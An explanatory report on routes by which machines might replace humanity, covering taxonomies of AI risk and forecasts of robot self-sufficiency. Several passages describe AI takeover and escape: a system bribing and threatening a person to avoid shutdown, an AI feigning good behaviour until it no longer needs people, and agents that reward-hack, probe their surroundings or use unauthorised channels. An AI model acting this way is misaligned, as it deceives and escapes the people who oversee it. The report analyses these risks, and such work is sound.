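# Would machines replace humans by accident, by malice or by deliberate design with government help?

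## The question, its origin and how causes are sorted

The replacement of humanity by machines is a hypothetical development in which machines take over the roles humans play in sustaining and directing civilisation. Humans might lose power but survive, or they might die out. People who think it could happen disagree about the cause. Some expect an accident with a dangerous technology, some a malicious act, and some a succession that societies plan and governments support. It could also happen without anyone deciding on it, through the combined effect of many separate choices.

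The argument took its current form in the spring of 2000, when the computer scientist Bill Joy published a long essay in the magazine *Wired* and Stanford University hosted a public debate on whether robots would replace humanity within the century. Most of the causes discussed today came up then, usually mixed together.

### Joy's essay and Moravec's forecast

Joy was chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a computer maker he had co-founded, and had earlier written much of a widely used version of the Unix operating system. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, named three technologies that worried him: genetic engineering, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines. All three involve self-replication. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered microbe or a robot that can build robots may copy itself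 and spread beyond anyone's control. The technologies also depend more on knowledge than on rare materials or large plants, which would put them within reach of small groups. Joy wrote that such technologies "can spawn whole new classes of accidents and abuses".

That phrase covers two causes, and Joy's examples mix them. An engineered plague could come about "militarily, accidentally, or in a deliberate terrorist act". "Gray goo", self-copying nanomachines that crowd out living things and reduce the biosphere to dust, could result from a simple laboratory accident. Joy based his argument about robots on computing power. By 2030 machines might be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought enough for human-level intelligence. From one intelligent robot, it would be a small step to a robot species that makes evolved copies of itself. He also quoted, with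 some reluctance, a passage by the terrorist Theodore Kaczynski about people drifting into dependence on machines. His remedy was "relinquishment", by which he meant that societies should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and pursuing some kinds of knowledge, as the United States had done when it gave up biological weapons.

It is hard to tell whether Joy worried more about accident or abuse, because his answers varied between interviews that year. In *An Interview with Bill Joy*, he told Walker that he feared an ordinary business venture with an unforeseen and disastrous outcome more than a James Bond villain. In Salon's *Killjoy* he said nearly the opposite, that commercial companies did not worry him and that he wanted to avoid a world in which "crazy people" could design new diseases on their own computers. Both fears involve people building the technology on purpose, but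 neither requires anyone to want machines to replace humans.

Hans Moravec expected machines to replace humanity, and the prospect did not trouble him. He helped to found the robotics institute at Carnegie Mellon University and spent the 1970s teaching a robot to cross a room. Joy quotes his comparison of humans to the marsupials of South America, most of which died out within a few thousand years after northern mammals could cross the new isthmus of Panama. Moravec argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford to live. He thought governments could delay this for a long time with taxes and with laws that kept the robot industries cooperative. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) called the result "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race".

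Moravec acknowledged that the arrangement was risky. The same essay lists "accident, unintended interactions or human malice" as possible sources of a rogue robot or corporation, so Joy's two causes were also ways his plan could fail. In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 profile for *Wired*, Platt objected that a second set of rules to catch robots that broke the first set looked unstable, and Moravec agreed that it was. His example was a robot company that goes bankrupt and leaves its research division running in space with no one in charge.

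### The Stanford symposium

On 1 April 2000 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter brought eight speakers to Stanford for a symposium titled "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" The event was a response to two 1999 books in which Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had independently forecast that computers would surpass people "intellectually and spiritually", as the webcast notice in Foresight Institute's *controversial spiritual robots debate now online* put it. About 1,000 people came, by Salon's count. An attendee wrote in Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines* that an overflow room with live video also filled up.

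Joy argued for relinquishment, and two speakers opposed him directly. One was Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher. According to Craig Kaplan's unofficial notes, excerpted in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls* (2000), Merkle argued that without research people would not know what they were talking about, that "bad guys" would get the technology anyway, and that it could save lives. He divided the dangers into "accidents or deliberate misuse", much as Joy had, and wanted to know whether a given technology favours attack, like nuclear weapons, or defence, like castles. When Joy asked which side biological weapons favour, Merkle said he was not sure.

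Moravec, the other opponent, compares Joy's technologies with dynamite in organism.earth's transcript of his talk, *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*. He says that knowledge of how to make dynamite has spread everywhere and isolated attacks do happen, but societies have developed countermeasures, much as organisms developed immune systems. He says the possibility of stopping the new technologies is "essentially zero", because each small improvement lets one company grow at another's expense. His argument about competition could hold even if nobody were enthusiastic about robots.

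The remaining speakers disagreed more about timing than about danger. Kurzweil was confident that faster chips and brain scans would lead to intelligent machines. John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms (programs that improve by a process like natural selection), replied that software had advanced far more slowly than hardware. On the dangers, he looked back to the Manhattan Project and recommended bodies for regulation and discussion to avoid irreversible mistakes. John Koza, who also worked on evolving programs, estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, assuming about 10¹² connections that each handle about 10³ signals a second. The astronomer Frank Drake talked mostly about radio telescopes.

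Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, was the one who said no. In his answer, later posted on The Technium as *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, he argued that replacement is rare in nature. He said most new species find a new niche and leave the old species in theirs, and most extinctions come from climate change, comets or self-inflicted trouble. The analogy is only moderately reassuring, because Moravec's marsupials are an example of replacement, and people build machines specifically to do what people already do.

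Salon reported that the crowd liked Joy's case but his fellow scientists were unconvinced. The panel is poor evidence of what experts in general believed because, as Slashdot's attendee noted, Hofstadter admitted that he had invited no serious sceptic about machine intelligence. The sharpest disagreement of that spring concerned values. Moravec held that machine successors would be a higher form of evolution, which humans should be proud to usher in even if the machines wiped them out. Later writers call this kind of view successionism, meaning that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to take humanity's place. Joy replied in the Salon interview that human evolution has long been cultural, and that societies can refuse an efficient outcome they dislike, as they do when they pay for a social safety net. He claimed that societies can steer, that is, choose where a technology leads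 and enforce the choice. Moravec's estimate of "essentially zero" amounts to denying this.

### Degrees of replacement and routes to it

The mildest degree of replacement is job loss, as when a robot takes over a warehouse job but humanity stays in charge. Even total job loss falls short of full replacement. In Moravec's retirement scheme, people do no necessary work but keep the vote, and with it some control over the machines that feed them. Losing that control would lead to the next degree, disempowerment, in which humans survive, perhaps in comfort, but can no longer decide what happens to them collectively. The last degree is extinction.

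Extinction can also happen without replacement. At Stanford, Hofstadter distinguished a "High IQ" route to destruction, in which intelligent machines take over the earth and perhaps eliminate people, from a "Low IQ" route, in which mindless nanomachines turn everything into gray goo. Gray goo would end civilisation and put nothing in its place. A plague would do the same unless machines could already mine, build, power and repair everything they need without human labour. Machines could not do this in 2000, so many of the disasters in Joy's essay would not lead to replacement, because the machines would not outlast people for long.

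Four routes lead to replacement, and the intentions of the people involved tell them apart:

- On the accident route, nobody intended the machines to escape control or to displace people.
- Malicious release means that a person or group sets a dangerous system loose in order to do great harm.
- In a planned succession, people with power choose that machines should take humanity's place.
- Drift is the route on which many separate decisions, none of them aimed at replacement, add up to it.

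Joy also had the idea behind the last of these, but he applied it to the environment. He told Walker that individuals can each behave reasonably and together produce an outcome that is unacceptable for everybody. He considered the new technologies a more direct threat than environmental harm.

In AI research, misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. It is the usual mechanism in accident scenarios, and it matters more as systems act more on their own. An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line, so a wrong goal can lead to wrong actions before anyone has read any of its output.

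### Two meanings of "deliberate"

People discussing "deliberate" replacement can easily confuse building powerful machines on purpose with choosing to replace humans. Joy noticed the difference in his own case. He had deliberately spent his career making computers more reliable, and it now seemed to him that he might be helping to make possible "the technology that may replace our species", though he did not want that to happen.

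Nearly every scenario includes deliberate building. Engineers intend to make the system capable, firms intend to sell it, and governments often want it before their rivals have it. The exceptions are exotic, such as a program that astronomers pick up in a signal from another civilisation. State funding for laboratories or chip factories is therefore no evidence that the state has chosen succession. Evidence of that choice would have to show that officials want machines to replace humans, or that they could stop the process but let it continue because they welcome the outcome. Foreseeing the outcome is not enough. If a minister expects automation to weaken her citizens' control over events but approves it because the neighbouring country has done so, her decision counts as drift.

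### Yampolskiy's grid

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made an early attempt to sort the causes systematically in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015). He classified the ways an AI system can become dangerous by stage, before or after deployment, and by four causes. Three of the causes are external: somebody makes the system dangerous on purpose, somebody makes a mistake, or something in the environment interferes. The fourth is internal, where the system modifies itself. He gave examples for each of the eight combinations, some of them far-fetched.

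| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | An army builds a killer robot, or an insider sabotages the code | Designers give the system goals that conflict with human values | Researchers run a program from an alien signal | A self-improving system acquires goals of its own as it grows |
| After deployment | Hackers flip a sign, and a system for curing cancer starts to maximise it | The system misunderstands an order, or a user gives a foolish one | A cosmic ray flips the bit that kept the system friendly | A superhuman system feigns harmlessness for years and then takes over |

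Yampolskiy considered the "on purpose" column the most important problem in AI safety, at a time when most researchers in the field worked on poor design. He argued that a malicious designer can also build in every other kind of fault, so malicious design includes the worst of the rest and is the hardest to defend against. This argument is about how bad the worst case would be, and it includes no estimate of how often anyone would try or succeed.

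Yampolskiy conceded that most of the problems fit several cells, and that the line between before and after deployment blurs for a self-improving system. The grid is also limited for the question of replacement, because it sorts the ways a machine can go wrong, and machines could replace humans without going wrong. Drift, for example, could proceed with systems that do just what their owners ask. Yampolskiy came close to this point when he remarked that even a well-designed, benign system may pose a significant risk simply through its superior intelligence, but he ranked competition with human workers as a mild danger and gave it no cell. Planned succession would have to share the "on purpose" column with viruses and killer robots, although its supporters would see it as closer to raising children.

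### Critch and Tsimerman's tree

A decade later, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman started from the outcome instead of the machine. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers omnicide, an event that kills all or almost all humans. They wrote the paper partly for people who hear warnings about extinction and ask "But how?"

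Critch and Tsimerman use a decision tree to sort the causes. They first ask whether an intent to kill lay behind the deaths. If not, the omnicide is unintentional. If so, they ask who held the intent: states, institutions, individuals, or the AI itself. The resulting five categories cover every case by construction. To keep them from overlapping, Critch and Tsimerman put each scenario into the first category that fits, in that order. They also borrow the doctrine of transferred intent from homicide law. If somebody means to kill a few people and nearly everyone dies as a result, the whole omnicide counts as intentional.

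A story illustrates each category. In the unintentional one, robots become friends, then legal persons, then most of the workforce and the electorate. Solar panels earn more than crops, farming stops, and most of the remaining people starve. In the story about states, armies of drones with hard-coded red lines are deployed on every contested border. One violation triggers an automatic response that crosses a deeper line, and the responses escalate into general war. In the story about institutions, a robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen and hopes to bargain with the vaccine. In the story about individuals, terrorists rehearse the end of the world in simulators until the plan works. Some of them want a "fresh start" in which AI replaces humans.

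These stories are illustrations and have no probabilities attached. They show that the two steps sort by something other than the four routes. The unintentional story is a clear case of drift. The drone war counts as intentional because the armies meant to kill enemy soldiers, but no general wanted humanity to end or machines to escape control, so anyone interested in how people lost their place would call it an accident. The order of the categories can also matter. In the story about institutions, governments attack the companies with military force before any company releases a pathogen, and a strict reader might trace the deaths back to a state.

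The tree covers only killing. Critch and Tsimerman say they leave out infertility and falling birth rates because killing is more abrupt and so arguably more urgent to prevent, and they apologise in case the omission is a moral failing. The tree also excludes disempowerment, because a population that lives on without power has not died. They give gradual disempowerment one sentence, in their list of related work. These limits are reasonable for a study of omnicide, but they remove a large part of this report's subject. For example, the tree has no branch for a planned succession in which a government encourages its citizens to have no children and leaves the country to machines, without killing anyone.

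### The machine with its own aims

Suppose a company trains an AI system to manage its business. The system ends up with a goal nobody gave it and takes control of other computers, then of factories, because control serves that goal. On Yampolskiy's grid this is "by mistake" if the fault lay in the design and "independently" if the system changed itself, though investigators might be unable to tell which. If everybody dies, Critch and Tsimerman would class it as omnicide by AI that no human intended. In their own example, a social media system tries to avoid being shut down. It bribes and frightens an employee of another company into copying a more general AI for it, and wins the war that follows. Disempowerment comes first, with the survivors living pleasantly under machine rule. Extinction follows once the machines have an economy that can run without people and turn the biosphere into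 building material.

This is an accident if judged by the humans' intentions, but deliberate if judged by the AI's, assuming it has any. The two descriptions don't conflict, but if a discussion switches between them, one side will keep pointing to a plan while the other keeps insisting that nobody planned anything.

From here on, this report classifies each route to replacement by what humans intended and notes the AI's own aims separately. The main reason is that speeches, budgets, contracts and votes provide evidence of human aims, while researchers have to infer an AI system's aims from its behaviour and internal workings, and philosophers dispute whether "aim" is the right word at all. This rule puts a malfunction with no aim behind it under the same heading as a system that plans against its makers. The separate note is necessary because the defences against these are quite different.

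Some cases are hard to classify. The employee who copies the AI out of fear and for a bribe releases it knowingly but has no wish to do great harm, so this still counts as an accident. Yampolskiy imagines activists who free a system from its laboratory because they believe all intelligent beings should be free. Their case falls somewhere between accident and malicious release, because they intend the escape but not the damage.

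### AI systems in late 2026

In 2000 the question was about machines that did not exist. By late 2026, AI agents do long stretches of skilled computer work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. It cautions that METR's tests are unreliable beyond that length. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) reports that about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a break-in at another company, Hugging Face, during a security evaluation in July. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) states that the company now has an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and that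 people still set its research priorities.

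## What machines must be able to do before they can replace people

Machines still could not outlast people for long, just as they could not in 2000. If everyone died tomorrow, power stations would fail with nobody to refuel or repair them, and the data centres that run today's AI systems would shut down. To replace people by any of the four routes, machines would have to be able to keep themselves running.

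Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, turned this condition into a forecasting milestone in January 2026. She calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human had suddenly died. It would need a machine economy that could sustain itself without human labour. She writes that AI systems that wiped out humanity before reaching this point "would be taking themselves down with us".

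### From quartz to repair

Electricity is the most urgent need. In Cotra's scenario, robots would have to maintain the power supply and the buildings that house the chips just to keep the AI systems from shutting down. To expand, the AI systems would also need robots to extract high-purity quartz from specialised mines, turn it into silicon wafers, and etch circuits into the wafers with lithography machines, which print patterns with light. The robots would also have to build new data centres and power plants. Over longer periods, the AI systems would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with pollution from their own industry, and protect themselves against geomagnetic storms.

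*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, about how soon machines could do all this. Much of Lee's doubt is about repair, because robots wear out. A human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repair after a few days. Engineers do not know how to make a steel finger that heals as a cut human finger does. Lee also thinks robot hands are far behind human hands in touch and fine control. Cotra suspects that today's robots are limited more by their "brains" than by their bodies.

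Someone or something also has to direct the work, and much of the knowledge this requires exists only in people's heads. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which setting prevents which fault on a particular machine. Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI systems on that knowledge by then, because automating the work is profitable, or that the systems will be capable enough to work it out from textbooks and experiments. Her first answer depends on factory owners letting AI systems practise on their equipment. The second depends on a general skill at physical experimentation that no system has yet shown in a chip factory.

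Machines would have to actually do the work, not just be able to do it. An AI system that could run a power station would be no closer to surviving without people if people still ran the station. Cotra expects chip makers and AI companies to automate their own operations quickly once they can, and doubts that regulation or habit would delay them by more than a couple of years.

### Closure

Engineers worked on a version of this problem for the Moon. In 1979 Robert Frosch, the head of NASA, said in a speech that a machine able to copy itself might take "a decade or so" to develop. According to Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), he then pressed a 1980 NASA summer study to take the idea seriously, and four participants broke away to work on it. (Merkle is the nanotechnology researcher who opposed Joy at Stanford.) The study's proceedings, *Advanced Automation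 for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), include a design for a factory that would grow from a 100-ton "seed", roughly the payload of four Apollo missions.

Robots would melt lunar soil into basalt paving and dig more soil from a ring around the site. One section of the factory would extract metals and chemicals, another would make parts, and a third would assemble them into machines, all under a canopy of solar cells. The team assumed the seed factory could make its own mass in new machinery each year. If the copies also helped build one another, output would reach about a million tons a year after ten years and nearly four billion tons after eighteen, close to the world's industrial output at the time.

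These figures assume complete closure. Closure is the share of its own parts that a manufacturing system can make, and the study's section on *Feasibility* extends the idea from matter to energy and information. A factory that gets its instructions from Earth, for example, lacks full closure in information. To test closure in parts, engineers would list every part of the factory and check that the factory could make it. But making a part may require another tool, whose own parts must then be added to the list. The list is finite if each part adds fewer than one new part on average, but if each adds more than one, the list never ends and closure is impossible.

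The NASA team reviewed earlier studies of manufacturing in space, which estimated that 90 to 96 per cent closure was achievable. Engineers called the remainder "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which weigh little but are hard to make.

Even at 99 per cent closure, the supplier controls how fast the system can grow. A 100-ton factory would need one ton from Earth for every copy. Ten doublings would produce 1,024 factories, and the next doubling would take another 1,024 tons of imports. If Earth can send only 50 tons a year, the Moon can gain only 50 factories a year, however many it already has, so growth stops being exponential. In general, a system with closure *c* that receives a mass *S* of imports each year can add at most *S* / (1 − *c*) of new machinery a year. Raising closure from 96 to 99 per cent makes this limit four times as high,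 but only full closure removes it. If the supplier disappears, growth ends at once, and the existing factories fail as their imported parts wear out.

Measuring closure by weight also understates the gap. The missing one per cent of a robot might be its processors, which require one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Without people to supply them, machines would have to make the processors themselves.

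NASA never paid for the project. The team had proposed starting with a robot arm that assembles a copy of itself from supplied parts, then giving it only metal bars and sheets, and finally only ores and soil. Robot arms already help make other robots in factories, but from parts and materials brought in from outside.

### How fast machines could multiply

Suppose a self-sustaining economy starts with a million robots and grows to ten billion, more than one for every person alive. That 10,000-fold increase takes about 13.3 doublings (log₂ 10,000), or about 13 years at one doubling a year and about 66 weeks at one every five weeks.

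The most detailed case for a doubling time of about a year comes from *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Binder starts from the American government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. He calculates the highest growth rate that all industries could sustain together if they reinvested everything left after meeting one another's needs and replacing what wears out. The present economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it makes, and because extra factories are of little use without extra workers, a shortage that robots would remove.

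In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder calculates a growth rate of about 0.56 a year if equipment runs the same hours as today, which means a doubling in about 15 months. Longer operating hours raise the rate to about 0.79, or a doubling in ten and a half months. If robots and computing cost ten times what he expects, a doubling takes just over two years at today's hours.

He also estimates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks, because round-the-clock work at $30 an hour is worth about $260,000 a year. This payback time compares the robot's cost with human wages. It is not a doubling time, which would depend on how soon the robot could reproduce the mines and power stations it depends on.

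Some of Binder's assumptions are cautious: he allows no new technology and uses production methods from 2017, when factories were designed around people. But he also makes the generous assumptions that AI can do every job involved and that the owners reinvest everything. If they reinvested half, a doubling would take 20 months and reaching ten billion robots would take about 22 years. Giving up fossil fuels would push the doubling time closer to two years.

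The start would be slower still, because today's economy makes too few of the machines that make other machines. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder models the transition and finds that energy output would most plausibly take four to five years to double the first time and about half as long the second. Energy is also a serious constraint on the worked example, because at Binder's allowance of about one kilowatt per robot, ten billion robots would draw ten terawatts, the output of ten thousand large nuclear reactors.

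Readers of Part 1 objected that chip production might be a bottleneck, particularly the supply of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Binder replied that chip making is a small part of the total capital, and that more investment could make up for long delivery times. He conceded that he had not examined the question in detail, and that his tables might hide a chip bottleneck inside a larger industry. The objection is strong because chips can be indispensable even if making them takes only a small share of the capital.

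Binder also addresses incomplete automation. He argues that if humans still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This argument works for economic growth while people are around, but it counts against him on replacement, because an economy that needs humans for one task in twenty stops when the humans are gone.

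Economists who assume full automation mostly accept the direction of the argument. Trammell and Korinek (2023) review the theory in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and find that growth would rise dramatically if machines could make more machines without human labour. Economists disagree mainly about whether and when production could do without people entirely.

*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, an online essay on self-copying machines, cites Carl Feynman's estimate that robotic factories with enough equipment and precision to copy themselves unaided could double every five weeks. The essay treats such factories as obviously physically possible, which is reasonable, but that doesn't show how fast they could copy themselves. At five weeks per doubling, an economy would grow more than a thousandfold in a year. Tesla's Shanghai car plant, one of the fastest-built large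 factories ever, took 168 days to construct, which is enough time for nearly five doublings at that rate.

A commenter on the essay tested the idea against an ordinary machine shop. A shop can make most of the parts of another machine shop, but it buys in electronics, hard cutting tools and perhaps bearings. The commenter guessed that a shop would need about five years to copy everything else, with much of that time spent on repetitive work such as making screws. A purpose-built robot factory would do better, but the fast estimates still tend to leave out a long period in which machines make most of what they need and the rest has to be bought.

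Much smaller machines might copy themselves faster. Freitas and Merkle describe a 2003 design, which existed only on paper, for a tabletop nanofactory that could copy itself in as little as twelve hours. Living things already double within days, but nobody has made one that builds computer chips.

### Robots, factories and chips in 2026

Robot production is growing fast from a small base. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, made the following estimates for the research institute Epoch AI.

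| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time of yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 33 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 42 months |

The six-month doubling time is even shorter than Binder's, but it measures how fast human industry can expand production of a new product, since people in ordinary factories make these robots from parts that the wider economy supplies. Denain and Rivière also think the trend is probably anomalous, because most humanoids can do little useful work and customers buy them mainly for research or publicity.

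Manufacturers have promised much more. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reports that Tesla planned to make 5,000 Optimus robots in 2025 and at least 50,000 in 2026, and that Agility Robotics has a factory that can build more than 10,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière put that factory's actual output at about 150 to 500.

The part that most limits production is the precision reducer, a gear that turns a motor's fast spin into a strong, slow movement at a joint. Even if robot makers bought the world's entire output of reducers, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Factories also take six to nine months to build at best in China, and usually two years or more in the West. Denain and Rivière consider a scenario in which robots suddenly become useful enough at the end of 2027 to create enormous demand. They think that by the end of 2030 the world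 could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Plants making ten million a year would still employ 40,000 to 120,000 people.

These numbers make some fictional timelines look too fast. In one story by Critch and Tsimerman, humanoid robots can do almost any human job by 2027, and by 2029 privately owned fleets mine and manufacture enough to sustain their own growth. By Denain and Rivière's estimates, building factories would take up much of 2028 even if the robots were ready. But their estimates leave out robots that build robots and superintelligent management, either of which could speed things up later.

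Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how much of the chip supply chain could run without people. Cotra proposes mapping it step by step, beginning with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, and says AI companies' orders already strain its capacity. A robot economy would need far more chips. Binder adopts an estimate that matching a human brain takes about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the same figure Koza gave at Stanford in 2000. A current server with eight AI chips performs about 30 times that, so ten billion robots working at once would need roughly 330 million such servers. The brain estimate has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude, so the number of servers could be far smaller or far larger.

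Given the same facts, Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years, while Lee puts the chance at under 10 per cent within twenty. Lee's median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. Cotra expects general-purpose robotics to improve much as language models did, and notes that very capable AI might find a biological shortcut. Lee draws on his experience with delivery robots and self-driving cars, which worked well years before they spread. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job and hire a person for the rest, which is often cheapest. The evidence from 2026 fits Lee's view of the present better, since industry is still far from being able to sustain itself without people. It is weaker evidence about 2036, because nobody has yet seen how much more capable AI would affect robotics.

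### Control before replacement

An AI system could take control without a machine economy if it could keep enough people working, which Cotra and Lee both find plausible. Lee imagines a society in which an AI makes the high-level decisions and people with cameras and earpieces follow its instructions. He thinks this could become feasible a decade or more before robots could do everything. People would be disempowered but not yet replaced, because civilisation would still depend on their work.

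Pay is the simplest way to keep people at work. Binder expects that more people might take factory jobs early in an automation boom because the wages would be good, and no one would have to deceive them. Workers might not know or care whether their orders came from a manager or a machine. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, suggests in an interview with Rodriguez that superintelligent systems could coach even unskilled workers through construction tasks by phone until there were enough robots.

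An AI would most need to persuade investors and officials. A commenter on *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* expects that an AI that needed robot factories would behave extremely well, befriend everyone, and tell governments and venture capitalists about the wonderful possibilities of automation. Its makers would think they had succeeded, and would learn its real aims only once the factories could run without people. Good behaviour while an AI still depends on people is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

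Threats would be harder to use on the scale required. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of workers. Lee points out that these workers are spread across the world, since a mine in Chile needs people on site, and he doubts that they would tolerate being ruled by threats. An AI would have to watch and punish them almost everywhere, and a strike at a few chip factories or power stations could do it great damage. Workers could use that leverage only if they recognised what was happening and acted together.

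Humans would lose leverage as automation advanced. Cotra argues that once only thousands or hundreds of people were indispensable, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough to do the remaining work. She expects it to be hard to tell how close machines are to self-sufficiency, with robots doing most of the work and nobody sure how replaceable the last human workers are.

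## How machines could escape control by accident

An accident would have to get through five steps to end in replacement, and people could stop it at any of them.

- It starts with a fault or a misjudged goal. Training may have left the system misaligned, or its operators may have told it something false about its situation. Better training would stop the accident here, and so would tests that expose the fault before anyone uses the system.
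- The system then acts outside the bounds its operators set. Barriers between the system and other computers can prevent this, and monitoring can interrupt it if somebody acts on the alerts.
- The system persists after people discover the problem. They can still end it if they know where every copy is running and can cut off its power and passwords.
- It grows, gaining more computers, money, human helpers or robots than it started with. Security on other people's computers gets in the way, as do cloud companies that check who their customers are.
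- Human attempts at recovery fail. People can prevent this if they keep backups and can run essential services without the system. Until there is a self-sustaining machine economy, they can also refuse to do the work the system depends on.

If each step had a one in ten chance of following from the one before, one fault in 10,000 would end in a loss of control. The real chances are unknown, but they probably rise with each step, because a system that gets past one defence is likely to be better than average at getting past the next. Companies also run so many AI agents that even a rare sequence has many opportunities to happen.

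### Gray goo

The best-known example of such an accident involves microscopic machines rather than AI. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler described "assemblers", tiny machines that could build things, including copies of themselves. He warned, in a passage quoted by Freitas (2006) in *Molecular Manufacturing*, that artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than solar cells could crowd out real plants and fill the biosphere with inedible foliage. He also warned that artificial bacteria that eat almost anything could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. Such machines might be too tough, too small and too fast to stop, at least if nobody had prepared. Drexler concluded that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents" with them.

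The middle steps take almost no time in this scenario, because a machine that feeds on its surroundings and copies itself persists and grows just by working. Freitas argued in 2000 that people could build countermeasures if they put in the effort. Joy replied that a worldwide "nanoshield" itself looked so dangerous that he could not imagine anyone deploying it.

Drexler later withdrew the claim about accidents. *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, a 2004 paper he wrote with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued that free-living replicators would be unnecessary because a factory full of nanomachinery could make large amounts of anything, even though none of its machines could move about, live off natural resources or mutate. Drexler wrote for a general audience in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that the factories would also be simpler and more efficient, so nobody has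 an incentive to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator would need.

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology wrote that that engineering would have to combine five capabilities in one tiny machine. Freitas quotes the list, and each capability appears below beside its nearest equivalent for an AI system.

| Capability | What gray goo would need | Nearest equivalent for an AI system |
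|---|---|---|
| Mobility | Travel through the environment | Reach other computers over a network |
| Shell | Keep out harmful chemicals and ultraviolet light | Survive attempts to find and delete it |
| Control | Carry a full set of blueprints and computers to read them | Carry its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model |
| Metabolism | Break down random chemicals into feedstock | Obtain computing power, electricity and money |
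| Fabrication | Turn the feedstock into more machines | Install working copies and, in the long run, make chips and robots |

The fabricators in a nanofactory would have only the last of these and would be inert outside the factory. The center concluded that developing the technology carries "absolutely no risk" of gray goo by accident. It added that the laws of physics do not seem to rule gray goo out and that somebody might one day combine the five capabilities on purpose. It rewrote Drexler's warning to say that the world cannot tolerate "criminally irresponsible misuse". Phoenix and Drexler also thought governments should prohibit anything resembling a dangerous replicator. After the retraction, gray goo was a risk of malicious release rather than of accident.

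The claim of "absolutely no risk" goes further than the argument supports, because it assumes that nobody will ever build a free-living replicator for a harmless purpose and then lose control of it. Freitas and Merkle accept that accidents happen with any technology, and they compare the response to firefighting, which uses household extinguishers for grease fires, sprinklers for hotel fires and fleets of air tankers for forest fires. They expect a similar series of defences to work equally well against nanotechnology. But fire services have learned from a great many fires, and defenders against runaway replicators would at first have no comparable experience.

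### Whether the argument carries over to AI

The argument against accidental gray goo is that a nanomachine has only the capabilities somebody designs into it, and nobody has a reason to combine the five that gray goo would need. This argument doesn't apply to AI, because AI systems can gain capabilities nobody designed, and developers have reasons to combine the capabilities that could let a system escape control.

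AI systems learn their skills through training; engineers don't program each one. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever behavior led to high scores. Training can therefore strengthen a shortcut that scores well, a problem researchers call reward hacking. In an old example from OpenAI, a program trained on a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly and never finished the race.

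OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports something similar in a far more capable system. During one training run for an internal research model, agents developed two habits that nobody had specified. They increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the systems around them, and training reinforced this. They also passed more and more messages through channels they had no permission to use, a habit that OpenAI believes grew out of exercises in which it had allowed agents to work in teams.

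Customers pay for agents that can use other computers, work for hours and get around obstacles, so companies deliberately develop these skills. The same skills would help a system that had escaped human control.

Part of the argument still holds, though, because a model's weights do nothing without chips and electricity, much as a fabricator does nothing outside its factory. An AI system can move through an existing network, but it cannot make a data centre out of leaves and soil. That is somewhat reassuring about growth, but not about the first two steps, which AI agents took repeatedly in 2026.

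### The Hugging Face breach

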